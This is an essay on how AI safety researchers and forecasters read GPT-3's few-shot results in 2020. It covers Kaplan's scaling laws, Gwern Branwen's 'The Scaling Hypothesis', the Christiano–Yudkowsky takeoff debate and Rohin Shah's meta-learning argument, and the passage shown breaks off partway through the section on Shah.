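# How safety researchers and forecasters read GPT-3's few-shot results in 2020

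## What GPT-3 was and what its few-shot results showed

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The American company OpenAI described it in a May 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported there that the model could do many tasks after reading a handful of worked examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Over the next four months the paper became a reference point in an older argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, read the results as a sign that AGI could come from making existing systems larger. Several of them, and some forecasters outside the field, came to expect AGI sooner. Others, arguing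 largely from the same few scores and graphs, thought the paper showed little that smaller models had not shown already.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, software feeds the model text from the web and from books and adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Nobody labels the text or marks which task a passage might belong to.

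In the lecture *GPT-3*, Subbiah, one of the paper's co-authors, uses examples borrowed from a colleague, Alec Radford, to show that predicting text well takes more than grammar. A good predictor should give a higher probability to a cat that "sat on the mat" than to one that "sats" on it. It should also give the cat a higher probability than a whale that sat on the mat, which takes some knowledge of the world. After "2 + 2 =", it should rate 4 as more likely than 5, and after a remark that a film was terrible, it should rate one star as more likely than five. On this view, doing arithmetic and judging reviews are special cases of predicting what comes next.

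OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, appeared in 2019 and had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many, and its training text grew from 40 gigabytes to 570. The design hardly changed. Both models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Brown and colleagues list one difference from GPT-2's architecture, which is that some of GPT-3's layers let each token draw only on nearby tokens to save computation. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on such systems, describes the two models as "functionally similar". The workshop's participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from more parameters and more data.

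GPT-3 had both more parameters and more varied training text than GPT-2, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of these changes. The paper offers a cleaner comparison among eight GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens each. Differences among those eight come almost entirely from size and the computing power needed to train larger models. Training the largest took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. That figure comes from multiplying six operations per parameter per token by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. GPT-2 had needed some tens of petaflop/s-days.

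### A prompt in place of a training set

In 2020 developers normally adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it. They collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and trained the model further on them, which produced a specialised copy with different parameters from the original. This worked well on benchmarks, but it required a new dataset for every task. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score overstates its ability.

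Few-shot use skips the extra training. The user writes the examples into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue:

> Unscramble the letters into a word.
> criroptuon = corruption
> skicts = sticks
> gdaren =

For a model that has picked up the pattern, the most probable continuation is "garden". No parameters change, and the same network can translate French next. The prompt would be one-shot if it had one solved line instead of two, and zero-shot if it had only the instruction. In their few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option instead of having it write an answer.

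When given a word with every letter shuffled except the first and last, GPT-3 found the original 2.3% of the time with no examples, 8.6% with one and 15.1% with a hundred. Its accuracy rose more on an easier puzzle, in which the tester inserts stray punctuation between the letters of a word, from 8% with no examples to 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. No model in the series could reverse a word spelled backwards.

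"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses the term "in-context learning" for the improvement a model gets from material in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The paper describes the whole arrangement as meta-learning, or learning to learn, with an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is training, which changes the parameters over hundreds of billions of tokens. Much of that text contains small repeated tasks within a single passage, such as a run of sums or a list of words with translations, and a model predicts the later items better if it can pick up the pattern from the earlier ones. So training favours parameters that are good at picking up patterns. The inner loop is the finished model adapting to a prompt as it reads it. OpenAI did not build the inner loop deliberately; if this account is right, it emerged because it helped with prediction.

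In a footnote, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses "meta-learning" to cover both the possibility that the model learns a new task from the prompt and the possibility that it only recognises a task it met in training. Readers soon took up the question of which was happening.

### The scores that readers cited

Later models have long since passed all of these figures. Some of the main ones from May 2020 are listed below, in per cent.

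| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5, best fine-tuned model without access to documents |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6, same kind of model |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0, previous best |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6, best fine-tuned model |
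| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57, average college applicant |

The graph that most strongly suggested a trend shows average accuracy on 42 benchmarks for each of the eight model sizes. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rises faster, so the gap between them widens. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reproduced the graph and drew the same conclusion. Brown and colleagues wrote that the widening gap perhaps suggests that larger models are better meta-learners, but they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

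Larger versions of GPT-3 made better use of examples in the prompt, but how much better depends on the test and on how the gain is measured. On Natural Questions, the smallest model scored 0.6% with no examples and 1.7% with many, while the largest scored 14.6% and 29.9%. The gain from examples therefore grew from about 1 percentage point to 15, but the ratio between the two scores fell from 2.7 to 2.0. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a description, examples made almost no difference at any size. On LAMBADA, they raised the largest model's score by ten points and lowered the smallest model's by twenty. The LAMBADA examples were filled-in blanks, which made it plain that the answer must be exactly one word, something a bare passage does not show.

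The most dramatic results were in arithmetic, where accuracy rose abruptly with model size. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested the models on 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds and counted only exact answers. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and everything else less than a tenth of the time. The full GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five.

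To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to its arithmetic tests, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems, with the operation written as a symbol or a word. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, though the search would have missed the same problems in any other wording. They also found that the model's wrong answers often involved a failure to carry, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation.

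The weak results on long numbers turned out to be less informative about the model's abilities than they seemed. Subbiah reports a later test that changed only the format of the numbers, adding commas (3,456 instead of 3456), which alters how the software splits them into tokens. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 91.1% on four-digit addition and from 9.3% to 90.2% on five-digit addition. A score from a prompt is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a model can do than to a measurement of it. Readers in the summer of 2020 could suspect this but mostly could not yet quantify it.

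The analogy questions came from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which dropped them in 2005. A typical question asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". GPT-3 answered 65.2% of 374 such questions correctly after seeing examples, compared with 57% for the average applicant and 20% for guessing. The 13-billion-parameter model scored more than ten points lower than GPT-3. The paper rarely compared GPT-3 with ordinary people, which probably explains why this result was popular. It covers only one narrow type of question, so outscoring the average applicant is weak evidence that GPT-3 could match applicants on other tasks.

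GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, when given 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large, with no change to its parameters, but it had nearly 500 times as many parameters and, even with 32 examples, beat BERT-Large by less than three points. Its performance also varied widely between tasks. It came within three points of the best system at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but scored 49.4% at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than chance.

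"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a result that people liked to quote, though it had no score. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each in a sentence. Told that to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these crazy farduddles". For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it supplied a past tense, "screeghed". Because the words were invented for the test, the model cannot have memorised their use. But the demonstration consists of only five sentences, which the researchers produced in one sitting and judged themselves. One would also expect a good text predictor to inflect an unknown verb by its position in a sentence.

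One experiment measured free writing by asking around 80 Americans per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fiction and poetry were not scored, though they impressed some readers more than any benchmark result did.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported problems. GPT-3 did poorly on tasks that involve comparing two passages. On one hard test of whether a sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored at chance and GPT-3 scored only somewhat above it. A bug had left parts of many benchmarks in the training data. Removing the affected questions barely changed most scores, but the paper marked two sets of results with asterisks. It also noted that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person reads in a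 lifetime. It concluded that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and that some other approach, such as learning goals from people or training on images, would probably have to supplement it.

### The scaling laws

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect that a model of this size would be worth the money. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how prediction error falls with scale. The error measure is the loss: take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average. Lower is better. When the developer divides the available computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss follows

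$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, $C$ is 3,640. The fraction comes to about 85,000, and raising that to the power 0.05 gives a loss of 1.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the correct next token. With a hundredth of the compute the formula gives 2.22, or 11%.

The curve is very flat. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or dataset size removing only a few per cent of the loss. The law was exciting because it had held over many orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top. GPT-3 then extended the test by two orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues found only a slight departure from the predicted line, if any.

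The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not its ability at arithmetic, analogies or anything else a person would recognise as a skill. Kaplan and colleagues were explicit that they did not know how loss would translate into such skills. They suggested that smooth gains in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, as smooth economic growth gives no clue to the inventions behind it. The jump in arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters looks like an example of this. Forecasters therefore have a dependable trend line for loss, which matters only indirectly, but none for the abilities they want to predict.

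Kaplan and colleagues also expected their own law to fail, and they estimated where. Under their recipe, most new compute goes into larger models, so the amount of training text grows slowly, less than doubling when compute grows tenfold. A separate law in the same paper limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text. Together, the two imply that the loss can eventually fall only as $C^{-0.03}$, while the main formula has it falling as $C^{-0.05}$. At some point, the main formula therefore predicts a lower loss than the text allows. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues expected a breakdown at or before that point, though they thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the stage at which a model has extracted all the reliable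 information in the text.

In January that point seemed remote, many orders of magnitude beyond the models in the study. By May it was close, because GPT-3 had used more than a third of the compute and had about a sixth of the parameters at the central estimate. Extrapolating the trend to a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute meant going past the upper end of the range in which its discoverers expected it to break down. Such extrapolations could still be right, since the estimate was shaky and GPT-3 had deviated little from the trend, but the scaling laws of 2020 supported them less than the straight lines suggest.

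Later work revised the scaling laws. In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) added a term for the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and extended the same kind of curve to images, video and mathematical problems. In 2022, other researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the corrected balance of model size and text reaches the same loss with roughly a quarter to a half of the compute, depending on scale. The correction also undermines the predicted collision, which depended on the amount of training text growing so slowly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the current view is that a scaling law is a local empirical fit rather than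 a universal theorem.

### From the paper to the forecasts

OpenAI released the paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls remarkably little interest from researchers and little public discussion that wasn't dismissive. Those who responded at this stage had to rely on a long PDF because they could not try the model.

On 11 June, OpenAI announced an interface through which selected outsiders could send prompts to its models. Over the following weeks, they posted stories, working snippets of code and imitations of famous authors. Wider attention came in July, late enough that the AI Index gives that month as when OpenAI unveiled GPT-3. That month, two posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, argued that AGI might need no further breakthroughs and that large companies could already afford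 models a hundred times bigger.

Forecasts with specific dates came last. In August the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan published a revised timeline, and LessWrong users began posting probability distributions for the arrival of AGI in a shared thread. In September Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, circulated a long draft report on when AI might transform the economy.

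## Gwern Branwen's essay "The Scaling Hypothesis"

Gwern Branwen made the fullest argument of 2020 from few-shot learning to general intelligence. It first appeared as a long section on GPT-3 in his website's newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), and he later moved it to a separate page, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The section found readers quickly. On 10 June, Slate Star Codex's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) summarized the questions people were raising about the model, drawing especially on Gwern and a blogger called nostalgebraist, who already disagreed strongly about GPT-3.

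A bibliography dates *The Scaling Hypothesis* to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, but Gwern has kept revising it. A few passages have later dates, including a count of rival models from 26 October 2020, a footnote from that December, and an editor's remark from October 2025. He must have written other passages after May too, because the introduction mentions people experimenting with the model, which OpenAI allowed only from June, and an appendix on whether such models are agents discusses a robot system from 2022. The newsletter section had the same subtitle that the essay has now, so the outline is probably original, but any undated sentence could have been written later.

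### Why good prediction might require understanding

Gwern starts from what he calls the pretraining thesis, that a model that predicts human writing well enough must have learned whatever the writing depends on, including logic and cause and effect. He illustrates it with an imaginary model whose error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. Before training, the model's error is eight bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to about five, learning to spell lowers it to three or four, and learning which words go together lowers it to a little below three. At around two bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People doing the same prediction task reach about 0.7. Gwern says the intermediate figures are only illustrative.

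As a language model learns harder skills, its predictions improve by smaller amounts. A model with no grasp of pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream. Guessing adds one bit to its total loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's seventy-odd characters. Calling someone dead who was alive ten sentences earlier is a rarer mistake, and avoiding it lowers the average loss per character by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. By Branwen's account, most of what people would call intelligence lies in the last few tenths of a bit, so a tiny improvement late in training can matter more than a large one early on.

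Gwern had never found this argument convincing. It reminded him of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. A model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but training might never get its error that low. There might not be enough text, the model might have to be absurdly large, or it might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He saw GPT-3 as evidence that the method worked in practice, for a few million dollars of compute.

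### Memorised sums and learned addition

Gwern explains how a text predictor could learn general procedures by describing a large network as a vast number of overlapping sub-models, each predicting some of the text in its own way. Some memorise passages or rely on superficial features, while others encode something more abstract. The memorising ones are quicker to learn and easier to represent, which is what he means by "neural nets are lazy". If the model is small or there is too little varied data, training ends while the network still relies mainly on them.

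Gwern uses addition as his example. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure would take up. If so, a lookup table for two-digit addition would take no more space than the procedure, since there are only 10,000 ways to pair the numbers from 0 to 99. There are a million pairs at three digits and a hundred million at four, while the procedure for carrying stays almost the same size. GPT-3's training text contains so many sums, explicit and implicit, that a sub-model that memorised them would have to be enormous. After enough examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that adds. Gwern suggests that the switch from memorising to adding may be sudden, but he cites a 2021 paper there, so he may have added that part later.

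GPT-3's arithmetic results fit this picture fairly well, since accuracy jumped suddenly and the model sometimes failed to carry. The drop in accuracy at four and five digits fits less well, because length should matter little to a general procedure. Gwern attributed the drop to how the software splits numbers into tokens, and the large improvement from adding commas supports his explanation. But test scores don't show which sub-models a network contains, and a network with several partial tricks might have scored similarly. A better test would be to remove every sum of ten or more digits from the training text and then have the model add fifteen-digit numbers.

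Gwern explains few-shot learning as the same process applied to learning itself. Learning each small task in the training text separately takes up a lot of the network's capacity, while one general method of working out the task from the passage so far covers them all. He thinks GPT-2 was too small or too shallow to learn the general method instead, or that OpenAI hadn't trained it for long enough. He suggests that GPT-3's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, works like a second set of parameters that changes as the model reads.

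He also cited examples from outside language. OpenAI trained Dactyl to control a robot hand across millions of randomised simulations, and the trained network would probe whatever hand it was controlling and adapt to it. In CoinRun, a video game with many levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose group had been surprised to find meta-learning in its own systems, said that it simply happens when a system with memory is trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) on a series of related tasks.

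Gwern's argument depends on both a large model and varied data. The CoinRun result is evidence about variety, and the eight GPT-3 models are evidence about size, since OpenAI trained all of them on the same amount of text. No experiment in the essay varies both together for a language model, so it is still unclear how much variety a model of a given size needs.

### From one undesigned ability to the rest

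"The Scaling Hypothesis" bases its main conclusion on the fact that nobody at OpenAI had built few-shot learning into GPT-3. Gwern uses "blessings of scale" for a pattern he sees across the field. As networks, datasets and problems grow, training becomes more stable, the networks generalise better, and abilities appear that researchers had expected to need special machinery. If learning from examples came about this way, reasoning and planning might too. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributes a weaker form to DeepMind, in which the components of a mind also have to be very large, but people still have to invent them one at a time.

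Gwern argues from past cases that were picked because they had worked. Some of GPT-3's own results point the other way. At a size large enough for three-digit subtraction, it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Gwern could reply that bad prompts had hidden some of its abilities, and the commas show that this happens. But the same reply could be made about any failure, which makes the hypothesis hard to test at any particular size.

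Gwern didn't think that a bigger GPT-3 alone would amount to AGI. His answer to whether GPT is part of AGI was "Not the whole picture, but a big part". He borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison to a cake, in which learning from raw data is the cake itself, learning from labelled data is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. GPT-3 suggested to him that learning from raw data was finally starting to work. The model also had obvious handicaps: its design dated from early 2018, it could read only a short stretch of text at a time, and it had never seen an image. These made Gwern optimistic, because a poor version of the idea had already worked this well.

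### What surprised him, and what more scaling would cost

Gwern had expected a model with closer to 100 billion parameters. Results from earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had suggested to him that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss still followed the trend from much smaller models. Because he gave a size at which he expected trouble, his account is more informative than a general report of surprise, although he published it only after seeing GPT-3's results. He was also no longer a sceptic by then. The scaling hypothesis had sounded like numerology to him in 2004, but he had found it more plausible every year since 2010.

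Branwen concluded that developers could usefully scale models to trillions of parameters, on budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million, because the graphs showed no bend. He also expected many benchmarks to "fall" by 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, a pronoun test on which GPT-3 had scored 77.7%. He estimated the 10 trillion figure by eyeballing the graphs and didn't define "fall".

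Gwern offered comparisons for readers who found such budgets absurd. He estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million at list prices, which is also what IBM reputedly spent on the last version of its chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much computation as GPT-3. The fusion project ITER had cost more than 5,000 times as much money as GPT-3. He put GPT-3 at a little more than a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project and a model a hundred times larger at up to a hundredth, though his own dollar figures put the larger model closer to a fiftieth. Once trained, GPT-3 could write 100 pages using a few cents of electricity.

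The comparisons show that a large company or a government could afford the next step, and Gwern thought conviction was scarcer than money. Comparing the cost with ITER's can't show whether the step would be worth paying for, because that depends on what the larger model could do.

### The charge against AI researchers

Gwern also wrote that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens" or of why GPT-3 was possible, and that they don't learn from failed predictions. Through the mid-2010s, eminent people had warned of an "AI winter" and argued that brute force couldn't work, and he knew of few who had since admitted a mistake. He thought researchers would make the same reassuring public statements about AI risk whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, so he considered those statements meaningless. He asked anyone still sure that AGI was decades away whether they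 had made a written prediction of GPT-3's abilities, and what specific task or number would change their mind.

The argument holds if its premise is true, because a statement that someone would make in either case is not evidence for either. But Gwern supports the premise with general descriptions of what experts said and how they said it, and doesn't go through named people's forecasts. Even if he is right, readers have a reason to ignore the experts' reassurance, but not a reason to believe in scaling.

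Gwern's own side hardly does better on the test he sets. He calls the progress of the 2010s easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the brain in the 2020s. But asked in his own essay whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, he answers "Not that I know of". Moravec and others predicted the direction of progress, and perhaps the decade, but not the abilities. In his December 2020 footnote, Gwern complained that almost no researcher would say on record what models with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would be able to do, though he gave no prediction of his own.

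### A date in a footnote

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives no probability distribution or median date for AGI. Gwern wrote that the 2020s "should be quite interesting", depending on how much people invested in scaling and how fast computing power grew. In a passage of the introduction written after OpenAI had opened access, he called it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, much less start an arms race.

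The nearest thing to a dated forecast is in a footnote about when a model might predict text as well as a person does. Gwern's newsletter still links to this footnote, so some version of it is probably early. It starts from a guess that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a human. The evidence for that is thin. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 with examples had a perplexity of 1.9, meaning that it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 1.9 equally likely words. OpenAI had given a range of 1 to 2 for people, without a source. Gwern then halves GPT-3's loss of 1.73 and asks how much more compute the scaling law requires:

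$$\left(\frac{1.73}{0.86}\right)^{1/0.048} \approx 2.2 \text{ million times GPT-3's}$$

If the compute used for the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would reach that level in 2027. If better hardware and methods instead halved the cost every 16 months, the price would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and thought the 2027 result illustrated well why most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break.

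The answer also depends heavily on the guess about human error. If human error is 60% of GPT-3's, the same formula gives about 42,000 times the compute, and on the slower schedule the billion-dollar date moves to about 2030. If it is 40%, the formula gives about 200 million times the compute, and the date moves to about 2046. The calculation follows the curve far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail. It is better evidence of how Gwern thought about the problem than of when he expected AGI.

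### No curve for particular abilities

The weakest step in Gwern's argument, as he knew, is the one from a falling loss to particular abilities. He calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute should have a loss of about 1.24, some 30% lower, but when he asked what abilities that would bring, he answered "I don't know." For scale, he added that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. That comparison mixes units, because the 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and the 1.73 uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the real drop was about a quarter. If anything, the correction helps his argument, since the next thousandfold increase in compute should then lower the loss by at least as large a share as the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

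*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projects benchmark scores directly from the results of the eight GPT-3 models, because nobody can derive those scores from the scaling laws for loss. The method needs an existing test on which smaller models make some visible progress. It would have given little warning of three-digit addition, which only the largest model could do.

The issue came up again on LessWrong in November 2021, in a debate about whether AI's effects would grow gradually or arrive suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who leaned towards gradual growth, wrote that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, the leading defender of the sudden view, replied that it was important to have said so in advance. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, one of GPT-3's developers, who he said had done that.

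Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Matthew Barnett then backed Christiano with a graph of successive models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for comparing them. GPT-2 had scored 35.7 and GPT-3 20.5. Barnett judged that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level a year or two later, so he saw a jump, though not a very shocking one. He attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's marketing, but later withdrew the word "marketing".

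Gwern replied that the marketing had consisted of posting a paper. More seriously, he argued that the trend's continuation was itself news. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so a long trend lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding the next method, and many people had expected this one to stop. He also thought perplexity was the wrong thing to measure. One can't tell from a score of 0.80 bits per character on the Penn Treebank that a model will be useful, when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Nor had the curve shown whether few-shot learning would appear at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. He asked Barnett to name one person who had predicted it in 2018. Barnett couldn't, but said that this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured level.

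Yudkowsky took up Gwern's point, asking what it could mean to be a gradualist about the things that matter if they have no known relation to the smooth trend lines. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He said he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any current benchmark by the same gradual methods, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he disliked those.

Barnett and Gwern contradict each other less than their tone suggests. GPT-3's perplexity was roughly predictable, but nobody had predicted what the model would be able to do at that perplexity. They disagree about whether forecasters could learn to predict abilities from perplexity. This is sometimes possible. Google had found a nearly linear relationship between its chatbot Meena's perplexity and people's ratings of its conversation, a result Gwern cited in his essay. GPT-3's average benchmark score also rose smoothly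 with size, though its arithmetic jumped. Barnett found it a bit suspicious that the abilities that jumped always seemed to be the ones that are hard to measure, but arithmetic is easy to measure. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore extrapolate average scores with some confidence but had much less basis for predicting any single new ability, though predicting new abilities is more useful for questions about AGI.

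The debate produced one concrete forecast. Christiano gave 8% to an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single event. Both thought gold was unlikely, one after looking through ten years of past exam papers, and this is more telling than the difference between their forecasts.

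### The 2022 review and later verdicts

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern wrote that the curves still hadn't bent and new abilities were still appearing. Several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and Google and DeepMind were prioritising scaling, so he had been too gloomy in 2020 about other developers. In his 2020 essay, he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race that ended in models a hundred times larger, trained on images and video as well as text and controlling agents across thousands of tasks. He added the answer "Roughly, yes" in October 2025.

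The review also made predictions for the next two years, and Gwern later added verdicts on many of them. Some of the clearer ones follow.

| Prediction, May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong, and the most important miss, because of ChatGPT |
| The largest vision models will resist images that attackers have altered to fool them | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the question |
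| Models in continuous training will keep learning without special methods | Research strongly supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did |

Gwern's mistaken prediction about ChatGPT concerned how companies would behave, and he doesn't much regret it, since nobody inside OpenAI had foreseen the public's reaction either. The second and third rows matter more for his theory because they directly predict which abilities would come from size. He had listed both as speculative blessings of scale that would soon be confirmed, but by his own account neither had clearly appeared in practice by 2025. He attributes the result for vision models partly to a shift of interest towards small models, which left that prediction untested. He was more accurate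 when he predicted that neural networks would succeed in a whole area than when he named a particular property that size would bring.

In 2022, Branwen still gave no median date for AGI. He mentioned other people's forecasts of 2029 and said to disregard them if China invaded Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. More generally, he expected most of what people were imagining to happen within 10 to 20 years, but most of it not to happen within two.

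In 2020, Gwern thought that the standard benchmarks had missed most of what was striking about GPT-3's writing. He suggested that better tests might resemble the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the researcher François Chollet in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC's first successor, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test in November 2026, according to results from the organisation ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

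The next successor, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1% and people could solve all of it. By November, Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. Building Astra and Fable took much more than scaling up text prediction, so their scores support the strong scaling hypothesis only loosely. They support Gwern's complaint about forecasting better, since extrapolating from the March scores would not have predicted the November ones.

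## Whether few-shot prompting was learning: Rohin Shah and nostalgebraist

Gwern's case for scaling starts from the premise that GPT-3 had picked up a general ability to learn from examples. Readers of the GPT-3 paper were arguing about that premise within days. Some thought the model worked out new tasks from its prompt, while others thought it only used the prompt to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Either view can explain why scores rise when the prompt contains examples, so the paper's main graphs couldn't settle the question.

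### Shah's case for general reasoning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. He posted a draft of his summary of the GPT-3 paper in the LessWrong thread announcing the model. The newsletter's 3 June 2020 issue had "Meta learning by GPT-3" in its title.

Shah had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on diverse enough tasks could give a network a general ability to reason that would let it adapt quickly to new tasks. He called GPT-3 "a powerful demonstration of this hypothesis". Researchers who wanted quick adaptation usually designed for it, as with MAML, a method that trains a network so that a few further adjustments to its parameters are enough to specialise it. GPT-3 seemed to have gained this ability from the variety of its training text alone.

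Shah pointed to the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores, which widened as models grew, and above all to the sudden jump in arithmetic scores. He took the gap as a hint that training favours general reasoning more in larger models, though he noted that OpenAI's researchers hadn't said so outright. He concluded from the arithmetic results that GPT-3 really was learning how to add, partly because a search of the training data found few of the test problems and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1.

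Even if GPT-3 had not memorised the answers, it could have learned the procedure during training and merely used it when prompted. That would support Shah's claim that models learn general procedures through prediction. It would not show that GPT-3 could acquire a new procedure from a prompt, which is what "quick adaptation to new tasks" suggests.

Shah saw part of this problem too. The arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved examples, and he asked why one wasn't enough, since there are few other interpretations of addition to rule out. He didn't know what was going on inside the model, but he inferred from the paper that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given score, and so that something like the "strength" of general reasoning was increasing with size.

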